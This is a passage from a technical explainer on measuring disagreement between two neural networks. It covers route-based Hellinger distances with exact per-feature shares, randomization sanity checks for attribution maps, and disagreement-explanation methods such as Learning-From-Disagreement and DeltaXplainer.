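Other divergences also allow this grouping. Many of them are f-divergences, which have the form Σ q·f(p/q), where p and q are the two probabilities of an outcome and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Cruz, Calmon and Yu (2026), in *A Complete Characterization of Tensorizable f-divergences*, point out that adding a multiple of t − 1 to f(t) leaves the divergence unchanged. It does change the individual terms, and because f is convex, some multiple makes them all non-negative. For the KL divergence, the terms become p ln(p/q) − p + q. In the earlier photograph example, they are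 0.065 for "cat" and 0.161 for "dog" instead of 0.365 and −0.139, and they still sum to 0.226.

So exact non-negative shares exist for a family of divergences. They are hard to compute because a deep network has far too many routes to list.

### The calculation

The two networks need the same layout, so that each neuron in A has a counterpart in B. A fine-tuned copy meets this condition, but a small network distilled from a large one does not. Both walks must also start at the same output neuron. If A's routes started at "cat" and B's at "dog", the networks would share no routes and the distance would be 1 whatever they had learned. The two walks can also come from one network on two different inputs.

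A state of the walk consists of a neuron and the player whose turn it is there. Every layer also contains the stop state, and a route that enters it stays there until the end. T_A(s → s′) is the probability that A's walk moves from state s to state s′ in the next layer back, and T_B(s → s′) is the same probability for B's walk. The algorithm starts at the output neuron and passes three numbers per state back through the layers.

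The arrival probabilities m_A and m_B begin at 1 for the starting state and 0 for every other state. At each layer,

m_A(s′) = Σₛ m_A(s) · T_A(s → s′),

and likewise for B. The overlap g also begins at 1 for the starting state. It follows the same rule, with the geometric mean of the two networks' step probabilities in place of either one:

g(s′) = Σₛ g(s) · √( T_A(s → s′) · T_B(s → s′) ).

At the input layer, the share of endpoint s is

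H²(s) = ½( m_A(s) + m_B(s) ) − g(s).

The rule for g works because a route's probability is the product of its step probabilities, and the square root of a product is the product of the square roots. Multiplying the geometric means along a route therefore gives √(Π_A(r)·Π_B(r)), and g(s) sums this quantity over all routes that end at s. Summing g over all endpoints gives the overlap of the two route distributions, and H² is 1 minus that overlap.

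Suppose a neuron has incoming weights 7, 2 and −1 in A, and fine-tuning changes them to 6, 2 and −2 in B. In the Stopping Game, A's steps have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and B's have 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The geometric means are 0.648, 0.2 and 0.141, which sum to 0.989, so about 1% of the overlap that reaches this neuron is lost in this step. If fine-tuning had instead changed only the −1, to +1, the third step would lead to the same predecessor in both networks but with a different player to move. Because those are different states, the third geometric mean would be zero and the sum would be 0.9.

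The geometric means at a state sum to 1 only if both networks give each step from it the same probability. They sum to 0 at a neuron that is active in A and inactive in B, because A's walk always continues from there and B's always stops. All of the overlap that reaches such a neuron is lost.

The total overlap can therefore only shrink from layer to layer. One minus the total at any layer is the squared Hellinger distance between the partial routes down to that layer, so the calculation also shows how deep the routes go before they separate. If every neuron lost 1.05% of its overlap, as in the fine-tuning example, the overlap after 50 layers would be 0.59 and H² would be 0.41. The same H² therefore reflects larger differences per layer, on average, in a shallow network than in a deep one.

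The running time is proportional to the number of connections. Three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons have two million connections between them, but a billion possible sequences of neurons. Each connection appears twice in the walk, once for each player. Computing H² requires only the pass for g, while the map also requires the two passes for the arrival probabilities.

The recursion for the overlap is much older than its use on neural networks. *Testing Symmetric Markov Chains From a Single Trajectory* (Daskalakis, Dikkala and Gravin, 2017) states it for ordinary Markov chains, gives a short proof, and credits it to a 1978 paper by Kazakos. *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains* (2019) also credits Kazakos. Daskalakis and colleagues wanted to know how long a sequence they needed to tell whether it came from a known chain or a different one. *Playing the Network Backward* applies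 the recursion to backward routes and splits the result by endpoint.

### Why the shares are exact and non-negative

The proof needs one identity. For any non-negative numbers a and b,

½(√a − √b)² = ½(a + b) − √(ab).

Take a route r that ends at s, and set a = Π_A(r) and b = Π_B(r). The left side is the route's term in H². Now add up both sides over all the routes that end at s. On the right, the probabilities Π_A(r) sum to m_A(s), the probabilities Π_B(r) sum to m_B(s), and the square roots sum to g(s). The result is

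½ Σ (√Π_A(r) − √Π_B(r))² = ½( m_A(s) + m_B(s) ) − g(s) = H²(s),

where the sum covers the routes that end at s. H²(s) is a sum of squares and cannot be negative. Since every route has exactly one endpoint, adding H²(s) over all the features and the stop state counts every route once and gives H². A share is zero only if every route to that endpoint has the same probability in both networks.

The shares add up to all of H² on the given input. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can leave a remainder at the baseline, but the route calculation needs no baseline. It depends instead on the game that generates the routes, so the Stopping Game and the Routing Game generally produce different maps for the same pair of networks.

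In both games, each input feature has two endpoints. In the Stopping Game, the endpoint depends on which player has the turn when a route arrives. In the Routing Game, it depends on whether the last step followed a positive or a negative contribution. The disagreement map adds the two shares for each feature, which keeps the sum exact. The sign matters even in tiny networks. Suppose A computes ReLU(5 + x₁) and B computes ReLU(5 − x₁), with x₁ = 1. Every route in the Stopping Game goes to x₁ in both networks, but A's routes end with player + and B's with player −. These routes don't overlap, so x₁ receives a share of 1. If the endpoints had no sign, the share would be 0, even though x₁ raises A's output and lowers B's.

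### The choice of divergence

The KL divergence can also be computed exactly, layer by layer, for Markov chains, but it is infinite whenever A takes a route that B never takes. In ReLU networks this happens whenever a neuron that A's routes can reach is active in A and inactive in B. The Jeffreys divergence, which adds the KL divergences in the two directions, is then infinite too. The squared Hellinger distance stays between 0 and 1 because a route that only one network takes adds nothing to the overlap.

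The Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite, but it compares each network with the average of the two route distributions, which is not a Markov chain. To draw a route from the average, we would pick one of the networks at random and follow it all the way back. The steps so far would then be evidence about which network we had picked. If the route had passed through neurons that are more likely under A, the next step would probably be one that is more likely under A too. The next step therefore depends on the whole history of the route, but the recursion tracks only the current state.

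Cruz and colleagues provide independent support for these choices. They asked which f-divergences tensorize. When two outcomes are independent, such as two separate coin tosses, the divergence between the joint distributions should depend only on the divergences for the individual outcomes. They proved that any such rule must have the form

D = D₁ + D₂ + γ·D₁·D₂

for some constant γ. For KL, γ is 0 and the divergences simply add. For the squared Hellinger distance, γ is −1, which is another way of writing that overlaps multiply. They also proved that the only f-divergences with this property are non-negative combinations of KL and reverse KL, and the power divergences, which are based on the sum Σ p^α q^(1−α). The squared Hellinger distance is the case α = ½. Jensen–Shannon and total variation are not on the list.

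Their theorem concerns independent outcomes, whereas each step of a route depends on the current neuron. Failing to tensorize also doesn't prove that no fast algorithm exists. There is stronger evidence against a fast algorithm for total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete*, Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2024) proved that computing it exactly, even for sequences of independent biased coin tosses, is as hard as a broad class of counting problems with no known efficient algorithm. Such a sequence is a layered random walk in which the next step doesn't depend on the current state, so the exact computation is at least as hard for layered walks in general.

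We could still estimate the total variation or the Jensen–Shannon divergence by sampling routes, since the probability of any single route is easy to calculate in both networks. The shares would then no longer be exact, because of sampling error.

Wasserstein distances have a different problem. They measure how far probability must move, at minimum, to turn one distribution into the other, so they need a distance between routes. It isn't clear how far a route through neuron 12 is from a route through neuron 40, or how much a change of player should add to that distance. *Playing the Network Backward* notes that there is no standard choice of distance, and that the resulting problem has no exact layer-by-layer solution.

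These arguments do not single out the squared Hellinger distance completely. Any power divergence with α strictly between 0 and 1 is finite on routes that only one network takes, and its terms also multiply along a route. The same derivation then gives exact, non-negative shares of

α·m_A(s) + (1 − α)·m_B(s) − g_α(s),

where g_α uses T_A^α · T_B^(1−α) for each step. Only α = ½ treats the two networks symmetrically. The square root of the squared Hellinger distance is also a true metric, so the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. This is useful when comparing several versions of a model.

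### Two networks with their hidden neurons swapped

A small example shows how two networks can have different routes without any difference in their outputs. Network A has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output:

h₁ = 4x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ + 4x₂, output = h₁ + h₂.

Network B is the same except that the hidden neurons are swapped, so h₁ = x₁ + 4x₂ and h₂ = 4x₁ + x₂. At the input (1, 1), every hidden neuron equals 5 and both outputs are 10. The networks compute the same function, so any output divergence is zero on every input.

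In the Stopping Game, both output weights are 1, so each walk moves to h₁ or h₂ with probability ½ each. A walk at A's h₁ then moves to x₁ with probability 4/5 and to x₂ with probability 1/5. These probabilities are reversed at B's h₁. The four routes are as follows.

| Route from the output | A | B | Square root of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, then x₁ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| h₁, then x₂ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
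| h₂, then x₁ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| h₂, then x₂ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Each input has an arrival probability of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 in both networks. The algorithm finds the overlap without listing the routes. At the hidden layer, g is √(½ · ½) = 0.5 for each neuron, so the total is still 1 and the partial routes are identical. Every step from the hidden layer to the inputs has a geometric mean of √(0.8 · 0.2) = 0.4. At x₁ this gives

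g(x₁) = 0.5 · 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.4,

and the share of x₁ is ½(0.5 + 0.5) − 0.4 = 0.1. By symmetry, the share of x₂ is also 0.1. The total is H² = 0.2, and all of it arises in the last step.

A value of 0.2 may look small, but the two route distributions are easy to tell apart. Daskalakis and colleagues use the standard inequalities

H² ≤ total variation ≤ √2 · H,

which here put the total variation between 0.2 and 0.632. Its actual value is 0.6. Total variation determines how well an observer could guess which network produced a single route, and the best possible guesser is wrong with probability ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.2. The best strategy is to guess A after seeing "h₁, then x₁" or "h₂, then x₂", and B after seeing either of the other routes. It is right 80% of the time.

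Whether this counts as a disagreement depends on what we want to know. If B is an edited version of A, the map correctly shows that B's neurons have changed roles. If we only care about how the networks use their inputs, the 0.2 is an artefact of how the neurons are numbered.

### Separating arrivals from paths

The arrival probabilities alone give a lower bound on each share. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g(s) is at most √(m_A(s)·m_B(s)), so

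H²(s) ≥ ½( √m_A(s) − √m_B(s) )².

In the swapped-neuron example, the bound is zero for both inputs because their arrival probabilities are equal. Anyone who compared only the arrival probabilities would conclude that the networks agree completely.

We can also write down exactly what the bound leaves out. Let c(s) be the overlap between the two networks' routes once we know that they end at s, that is, after rescaling each network's probabilities for those routes to sum to 1. Then g(s) = √(m_A(s)·m_B(s)) · c(s), and the share splits into two non-negative parts:

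H²(s) = ½( √m_A(s) − √m_B(s) )² + √( m_A(s)·m_B(s) ) · ( 1 − c(s) ).

The first term measures the difference in how often the two networks reach the feature, and the second measures the difference in the routes they take to it. For x₁ in the swapped networks, c is 0.8, so the sum is 0 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1.

Reporting the two parts separately would make a disagreement map easier to interpret, because a feature can have a large share even when the networks treat it the same way. Suppose each network has one input feature, x₁, and two hidden neurons with the same positive weight on it. A's walk goes to h₁ with probability 0.9 and to h₂ with probability 0.1, while B's does the reverse. The share of x₁ is then 1 − 2√0.09 = 0.4, which is all of the disagreement between routes. That disagreement comes from how the output layer splits the walk between h₁ and h₂, but x₁ receives it because every route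 ends there.

The lower bound is also useful for comparing networks whose hidden neurons don't match, because it involves only the endpoints. One could calculate it for a large network and a small one distilled from it, as long as both take the same input features. The result would be the squared Hellinger distance between their arrival probabilities, a coarser measure than the full route distance.

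### The share of the stop state

In the swapped-neuron example, every route reaches the input, but a route that goes through an inactive neuron does not. Let A be the earlier network whose second hidden neuron is h₂ = max(−x₁ − 2x₂ + 33, 0), and let B be a copy in which the constant in h₂ is 29 instead of 33. At the input (10, 10), h₂ is 3 in A. In B the sum inside the brackets is −1, so h₂ is inactive. The output is 56 in A and 71 in B. The two networks have the same weights, so both walks go to h₂ with probability 5/7. From there, A's routes continue to the inputs, while B's end in the stop state.

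| Endpoint | m_A | m_B | g | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.371 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.119 |
| x₂ | 0.629 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.238 |
| Stop state | 0 | 0.714 | 0 | 0.357 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.286 | 0.714 |

The routes through h₁ have the same probability in both networks, so they contribute nothing. All the disagreement comes from h₂, and half of it falls on the stop state. The split is even because h₂ sends 5/7 of the probability to the inputs in A and the same amount to the stop state in B, and each of these two groups of routes contributes half its probability to H².

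The disagreement map shown over an image leaves out the stop state, so its shares sum to H² minus the stop state's share. In this example they sum to 0.357, while the full H² is 0.714. The split is exact for the full H² only if we count the stop state as an endpoint. A published map should give the stop state's share next to it, so readers can tell how much of the disagreement it omits.

The stop state can also hide disagreement. If a neuron is inactive in both networks, the routes that reach it end there in both, and any overlap they carry moves into the stop state and stays there. Two unrelated networks can therefore have a distance below 1 just because some of their inactive neurons coincide. *Playing the Network Backward* estimates the size of this effect with a simple model. Suppose a fraction q of A's neurons are inactive, and each of B's neurons is active with probability p, independently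 of A. At each layer, a fraction (1 − q)p of the overlap moves on and a fraction q(1 − p) enters the stop state. The rest disappears, because the neuron is active in only one network. Over many layers, the amount in the stop state approaches

q(1 − p) / ( 1 − (1 − q)p ).

For q = 0.2 and p = 0.5 this is 1/6, so H² cannot exceed 5/6 and H levels off at about 0.91. A distance of 0.91 would mean that the networks share no routes that reach the input.

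### Comparing only the routes that reach the input

To remove this effect, we can compare the networks using only the routes that reach an input feature. Let Z_A and Z_B be the probabilities that a route does so, which are 1 minus the arrival probabilities of the stop state. Dividing the probabilities of the surviving routes by Z_A or Z_B makes them sum to 1 again. The survival-conditioned distance is

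H²_surv = 1 − G / √(Z_A · Z_B),

where G is the sum of g over the input features. The survival-conditioned map gives feature s the share

½( m_A(s)/Z_A + m_B(s)/Z_B ) − g(s) / √(Z_A · Z_B).

These shares are also non-negative, and they sum to H²_surv with no share assigned to a stop state. Both Z_A and Z_B must be positive, since otherwise at least one network has no surviving routes to compare.

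The Routing Game shows why this adjustment can be necessary. In the swapped-neuron networks, all the contributions at (1, 1) are positive, but the Routing Game still sends half of the routes at each neuron down the negative branch, where there are no options and they stop. Three quarters of the routes end this way, with identical probabilities in A and B. This raises the overlap to 0.95 and lowers H² to 0.05, or 0.025 for each input. The other quarter of the routes survive, so Z_A and Z_B are both 0.25. The overlap of the surviving routes is 0.2, so the conditioned distance is 1 − 0.2/0.25 = 0.2, the same as in the Stopping Game, where no routes stopped.

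There are two equivalent ways to calculate the conditioned distance. The cheaper one runs the original algorithm and divides at the end, as in the formulas above. In deep networks, however, the probability of surviving can become too small for the division to be numerically reliable. The alternative is to adjust each step. Let ψ_A(s) be the probability that A's walk reaches the input from state s. It is 1 at the input features and 0 at the stop state, and at every other state it is the average of ψ_A over the possible next states, weighted by their step probabilities. The adjusted step probability is

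T_A(s → s′) · ψ_A(s′) / ψ_A(s),

which makes steps towards dead ends less likely and rules out stopping altogether. The adjusted steps still form a Markov chain, so the original algorithm applies to them directly.

Conditioning can make identical routes appear different when the two networks differ in how many of their routes survive. In the example where h₂ is inactive in B, all of A's routes survive but only 2/7 of B's do. The conditioned distance is H²_surv = 0.466, with shares of 0.170 for x₁ and 0.296 for x₂. The routes through h₁ had identical probabilities before conditioning, but dividing by Z_B makes them 3.5 times as likely in B, while their probabilities in A stay the same. They now contribute 0.108, almost a quarter of the conditioned distance, even though their weights and activations are the same in both networks. When Z_A and Z_B are far apart, the conditioned map should be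 shown with both survival probabilities, because it partly reflects the difference between them.

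## What the experiments on route distance found

*Playing the Network Backward* tests whether the distance between two route distributions tracks anything useful in real networks, a question that the proof that a disagreement map is exact does not answer. Using three image classifiers (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16), it compares trained networks with randomized copies of themselves, randomized copies with each other, and one trained network's routes on two different images. All of these tests concern the total distance. The paper reports no comparison of two separately trained networks.

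The published figures are values of H, the square root of the squared Hellinger distance, which we call the route distance. Between 0 and 1, H is larger than H². For example, a route distance of 0.94 means that H² is 0.88 and the overlap is 0.12.

### The cascading randomization test

The main experiment adapts a test for attribution maps that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They reasoned that a map can help debug a network only if it depends on the network's learned weights. For f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. They tested other methods by replacing trained weights with random ones and comparing the maps before and after. The cascading version randomizes the output layer first, then one more layer back at each step until the whole network is random. If the map hardly changes, it may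 show little more than the edges in the photograph.

Many methods appeared to fail, including Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and takes the low similarity between maps as evidence that they show which parts of an image the model uses.

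Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that low similarity supports much less than that. They also ran an occlusion test, blurring parts of an image and checking how well the map predicted the fall in the network's score. On this test, Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although Guided Backpropagation had done worse than all three under randomization.

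Noise explains part of this reversal. Researchers often compare the maps using the structural similarity index, which depends on how the two maps vary together. Random pixels are unrelated to any other map, so a method that returned them would get a nearly perfect result. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps them pass.

The procedure also leaves the lower layers intact until late in the cascade. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can respond to it either, so a faithful map should give the patch a low score both before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16 unchanged up to layer 12 and randomized everything above. The LRP maps still gave low scores to grass and the surface of a lake, and highlighted the outline of a fish. Skip connections preserve even more of the original output. When Binder and colleagues randomized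 one late convolutional layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores stayed clearly correlated with the original ones, so the map should have stayed largely the same, and it did.

The result can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. In that setting, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed.

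### Randomizing a network layer by layer

*Playing the Network Backward* runs the same cascade and measures the distance between the original network's routes and those of the randomized copy. It draws new weights for the convolutional and linear layers but keeps the trained normalization layers. In ViT-B/16, it also keeps the position information and the weights that produce queries, keys and values, so part of that network is still trained at the end of the cascade.

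In both games, the distance jumps as soon as the output layer is random, then levels off near the value for two fully random copies. The published graph shows only distances of 0.7 and above, which suggests that the output layer accounts for most of the rise.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose the weights into the output neuron in both networks are independent draws from the same normal distribution with mean zero. In the Stopping Game, a step can overlap only if its weight has the same sign in both networks, as about half do. Among these, differences in size reduce the overlap to about 85% of what identical weights would give. The total overlap after one step is therefore about 0.42, and the route distance is 0.76. No further overlap is lost in the layers below, because they keep their trained weights and original activations.

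The jump is so large because routes start at the output. Random weights there separate the two networks on the first step, even though the lower layers still compute the same features. Binder and colleagues' point about attribution maps applies in reverse. A map can stay similar because most of the network hasn't changed, while the route distance is already large.

Two theorems in *Playing the Network Backward* describe how the overlap shrinks with depth. Let B be a copy of A in which one layer has random weights from a continuous distribution symmetric about zero, and let N be the number of layers from that one up to the output, including both. For the Stopping Game, suppose that each neuron in these layers is active in B with probability at most η, whatever the routes have done closer to the output. Overlap can pass through a neuron only if the neuron is active in B, so each layer passes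 on at most a fraction η on average. Writing G for the overlap on routes that reach the input, as before, we get

E[G] ≤ η^N.

With η = ½ and N = 10, less than a thousandth of the overlap reaches the input on average. The bound does not cover overlap in the stop state. It also becomes weak for the survival-conditioned distance, which divides G by √(Z_A·Z_B). If both networks stop half their routes at every layer, this divisor shrinks as fast as the bound.

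The theorem for the Routing Game assumes that at every neuron active in both networks, the geometric means of the step probabilities sum to at most some number b below 1. Under this assumption, G ≤ b^N. The bound follows almost directly, because the assumption already implies that every layer loses at least a fixed fraction of the overlap. Random weights make the two sets of step probabilities differ almost surely, but the difference could be small. With b = 0.9, the bound still allows an overlap of about 0.35 after ten layers.

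### Why two random copies score below 1

To find out where the cascade should level off, the paper compares two copies of each trained network after replacing their weights with independent random ones. It repeats this 500 times per network, each time with two new copies and a randomly chosen test photograph. Starting from newly created networks would not have worked for ViT-B/16, because its output layer would contain only zeros and the two networks would have indistinguishable routes.

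| Network | Stopping Game | Routing Game |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.939 | 1.000 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.938 | 0.973 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.958 | 0.956 |

The standard deviations are at most 0.003. The survival-conditioned distance is 1.000 in all six cases, so the remaining overlap comes from routes that enter the stop state in both copies.

For VGG-16, we can extend the calculation above to see how large this effect should be in the Stopping Game. The first step leaves an overlap of 0.42. Each neuron that the routes reach is inactive with probability ½ in either copy. A quarter of the overlap, 0.106, is therefore at neurons inactive in both copies, and it moves into the stop state. Another quarter is at neurons active in both copies and continues, while the remaining half disappears. Each layer then adds 0.106 times as much to the stop state as the layer before it, so the total approaches

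0.106 / (1 − 0.106) = 0.118.

The calculated route distance is √(1 − 0.118) = 0.939, which matches the measured value to three decimals. The earlier estimate of 0.91 used a different share of inactive neurons and left out the overlap lost to differing weights. About nine tenths of the shared stops happen one step from the output, so the gap between 0.939 and 1 comes mostly from chance agreement about which neurons in a single layer are inactive.

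The Routing Game reaches 1.000 on VGG-16 because inactive neurons contribute nothing to the next layer, so the walk never moves to them. In ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, the even split at skip connections sends some routes to inactive neurons, and the GELU neurons in ViT-B/16 stop other routes.

### Maps that stay similar after randomization

*Playing the Network Backward* also runs the original test on attribution maps. It measures the rank correlation between the absolute scores in the trained network's map and those in the fully randomized network's map, averaged over 565 photographs. A value near 0 means the two maps rank the pixels in unrelated orders. The paper leaves out the structural similarity index, citing Binder and colleagues' criticism of it. In the table, LRP-ε is the basic LRP rule with a small constant that stabilizes its denominator, and LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions.

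| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.148 | −0.003 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.277 | 0.272 |
| LRP-ε | 0.341 | 0.250 | 0.165 |
| LRP-γ | 0.092 | 0.254 | 0.027 |
| Routing Game, exact αβ rule | 0.299 | 0.217 | 0.454 |
| Routing Game, tuned for localization | 0.284 | 0.180 | 0.450 |

On ViT-B/16, the Routing Game's map has the highest correlation of any method tested. This fails the original test, and the paper accepts that such a map is inadequate for debugging a model. It argues that the route distance shows where the sensitivity disappears. The two networks' routes have almost nothing in common, but adding up the routes that end at each pixel produces similar maps. The two networks with swapped hidden neurons were a small example of this.

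The similarity could have other causes. The αβ map depends on α and β as well as on the route probabilities. The Routing Game's last step also depends on the pixel values, which are the same in both networks. Integrated gradients use the pixel values too, and their maps still correlate at 0.2 to 0.3 on all three networks. The trained weights that remain in ViT-B/16 could also contribute. None of these explanations has been tested separately.

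The result also depends on the similarity measure. LIME and KernelSHAP maps on VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 have a correlation of about 0.86 after full randomization if we compare edge directions instead of pixel ranks. Both methods score patches cut along the contours of the photograph, so the patch edges appear in the map whatever the network has learned.

Passing the randomization test is also only weak evidence for the route distance. A checksum of the weights would change completely under randomization but would be useless for explaining a prediction. Binder and colleagues made the same objection to noisy maps. The route distance can also be large between networks that compute the same function, so a high value is not enough to conclude that the network has lost something it learned.

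### Comparing routes and maps image by image

If the route distance and the change in the map measured the same thing, the images with the largest route distances would tend to have the maps that changed most. The paper checks this on the 565 photographs at one intermediate step of the cascade, where the upper layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and most of the last block of ViT-B/16 are random. It compares four versions of the route distance (from two games, each with and without conditioning on survival) with four measures of map similarity (two for gradient maps and two for the exact Routing Game maps).

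None of the 48 resulting correlations is larger than 0.19 in absolute value. With 565 images, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.04, so the largest is probably not due to chance. But even at a correlation of 0.19, one ranking accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the other.

One worry is that the distance is already close to its plateau at this step, so the small differences between images could be noise. Noise is unlikely to explain them for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, because the two games' survival-conditioned distances rank the images similarly on those networks (correlations of 0.85 and 0.89). On ViT-B/16 the correlation is only 0.28, so noise is harder to rule out.

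Map similarities don't agree well with each other either. Across images, the correlation between the similarity of gradient maps and the similarity of Routing Game maps ranges from −0.10 to 0.30. This makes the near-zero correlations with the route distance less surprising. Conditioning on survival can also reorder the images. On VGG-16, the Stopping Game's plain and conditioned distances have a correlation of −0.30.

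### One network on two inputs

The remaining experiments hold the network fixed and change the image. One adds random noise to each photograph at nine levels, with standard deviations from 0.005 to 0.5, and measures the distance between the routes for the clean and noisy versions. The average distance increases with the amount of noise for both games on all three networks. This basic check shows that the distance responds gradually to small changes in the input.

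The other experiment tests whether two photographs of the same class produce more similar routes than two photographs of different classes. It uses 200 pairs of each type. For reference, it also pairs each of the 565 photographs with an image of pure noise, and compares 200 pairs of noise images.

| Network and game | Same class | Different classes | Photograph and noise | Two noise images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
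| VGG-16, Stopping | 0.513 | 0.607 | 0.663 | 0.320 |
| VGG-16, Routing | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ResNet-50, Stopping | 0.272 | 0.268 | 0.269 | 0.152 |
| ResNet-50, Routing | 0.786 | 0.902 | 0.943 | 0.739 |
| ViT-B/16, Stopping | 0.422 | 0.435 | 0.439 | 0.377 |
| ViT-B/16, Routing | 0.789 | 0.882 | 0.891 | 0.476 |

The Stopping Game separates the classes only on VGG-16, and the Routing Game only on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Assuming roughly normal distributions, we can estimate from the published standard deviations how often a random same-class pair would be closer than a random different-class pair. For the Routing Game, this is about 98% of the time on ResNet-50 and 92% on ViT-B/16. For the Stopping Game, it is about 89% on VGG-16, 68% on ViT-B/16 and 48% on ResNet-50, which is about chance.

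The choice of output neuron may account for some of the separation. Most of the distances are well below 1, so both walks in a pair must have started at the same neuron. When the two photographs belong to different classes, that neuron can represent the correct class of at most one of them. At least one walk therefore explains the score for an object that is not in its photograph, which could increase the distance even if the network processes the two photographs in similar ways.

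These figures also provide a baseline for the randomization results. In the Routing Game, two photographs of different classes are 0.902 apart within one trained ResNet-50, while two random copies of the network are 0.973 apart on the same photograph. On VGG-16, the Routing Game gives 1.000 even for two photographs of the same class in the same trained network, so its value of 1.000 for two random copies is no evidence that it detects the loss of learned weights. The gap is much larger for the Stopping Game on ResNet-50, with 0.268 for the photographs and 0.938 for the random copies, because its steps depend on the input only through which neurons are active.

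Conditioning on survival removes most of the remaining contrast. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and for the Routing Game on ViT-B/16, the conditioned distance is at least 0.99 for every type of pair. For the Stopping Game on ViT-B/16, it is 0.969 for same-class pairs and 0.974 for different-class pairs, a difference smaller than the variation between pairs.

### Checks on the disagreement map

*Playing the Network Backward* describes a software test of the calculation behind the map. On a small attention block, the test lists every route under two sets of weights and compares the resulting arrival probabilities and overlap with those from the layer-by-layer calculation. This checks the arithmetic, but not whether the largest shares fall on the pixels that matter to the disagreement.

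Checking that would require two networks with a known difference. Bley and colleagues created such pairs by fine-tuning networks on photographs with eyeglasses. A disagreement map between the original and fine-tuned versions should concentrate on the glasses. *Playing the Network Backward* reports no experiment of this kind.

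## Finding the features behind disagreement across many inputs

Disagreement maps, difference maps and the Shapley values computed earlier each describe a single input. A bank that has retrained its credit model may want to know which kinds of applicants now get a different answer. One way to find out is to run both models on many past applications and look for features that predict when their answers differ.

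### Training a third model on disputed cases

In *Learning-From-Disagreement*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) developed such a method at the payments company Visa for deciding whether to replace a production model. The people comparing the two models often don't know which features either one uses, so the method needs only the models' scores. It has six steps.

1. Score every case with both models, A and B.
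2. For each model, keep the cases with the highest scores, such as the top 5%. These are the cases the model has captured.
3. Set aside the cases that both models captured, which leaves those that only A or only B captured.
4. Use the true labels to separate correct captures from false alarms.
5. In each of these two groups, train a classifier called the discriminator to tell B's cases from A's.
6. Explain the discriminator with SHAP.

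The discriminator's inputs are "meta-features" that analysts propose, and neither A nor B needs to have used them. For two spam filters, a meta-feature might be the number of capitalised words in an email. If a high count predicts B among the correct captures, B catches more of the spam with many capitalised words than A does. If a high count predicts B among the false alarms, B wrongly flags more legitimate emails of that kind.

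Wang and colleagues first compared models that check whether a merchant is really a restaurant. They had about 3.8 million merchants and derived 70 meta-features from 2.5 years of card transactions. A recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads a sequence step by step, correctly captured more of the merchants with many active days, while a tree-based model captured more of those with few. Compared with a convolutional network, which looks for short local patterns, the RNN correctly captured more of the less active merchants and raised fewer false alarms among them. These results don't conflict, because each compares the RNN with a different model.

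The other dataset, Avazu, has more than 40 million views of online advertisements, and the models predict which views lead to a click. On sites with high click rates, an RNN correctly predicted more clicks than a tree-based model, but it also predicted more clicks that didn't happen. The simplest explanation is that the RNN gives higher scores to advertisements on these sites, whether or not anyone clicks. The meta-features that counted active hours never ranked near the top of the 168, which suggests that the RNN gained little from processing views in sequence.

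SHAP users normally rank features by their average absolute score. Wang and colleagues added three criteria, including contrast, which measures whether high and low values of a feature push the discriminator in opposite directions. To test the rankings, they used the top 15 meta-features from each to combine two click predictors into one. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random click scores higher than a random non-click. On a held-out day of data, the better original model had an AUC of 0.7397. The combined model reached 0.7455 with the usual ranking, 0.7460 with a mix of all four criteria and 0.7469 with contrast alone. Most of the gain came from combining the models rather than from the choice of ranking.

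The discriminator receives only disputed cases, so its explanation is about which model captured a disputed case, not what makes a case disputed. Suppose both models guess at random about newly opened merchants. Many disputed cases would involve new merchants, but A and B would each capture about half of those cases, so the explanation would assign little importance to a merchant's age.

### Decision rules for regions of disagreement

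*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) introduced DeltaXplainer, which learns from examples where the two models agree as well as those where they disagree. The method pools the training data of both models and labels each example 1 if the models predict different classes and 0 if they predict the same one. It then fits a decision tree to these labels and turns every branch that ends in "disagree" into a rule. The user sets the minimum number of examples per leaf, and a higher minimum gives fewer and shorter rules.

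To create pairs of models, Rida and colleagues took 10,000 records from a dataset, split them at a random point and altered the later part to imitate a change in the world. The alterations were random noise, shuffled feature values, and a shift that added two standard deviations to several features. They then trained two random forests, model A on the earlier part and model B on both parts.

On synthetic loan applications with a shift in age, salary and education, the method produced four rules. All four require a salary above 170,825 but differ in their conditions on education and age. One covers the 2% of records that also have an education level above 9.17 and an age of at most 129.62. The impossible ages presumably come from the simulated shift.

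The table gives average results over ten runs on ELEC2, a dataset of electricity prices. Precision is the fraction of flagged cases where the models disagree. Recall is the fraction of all disagreements that the rules flag.

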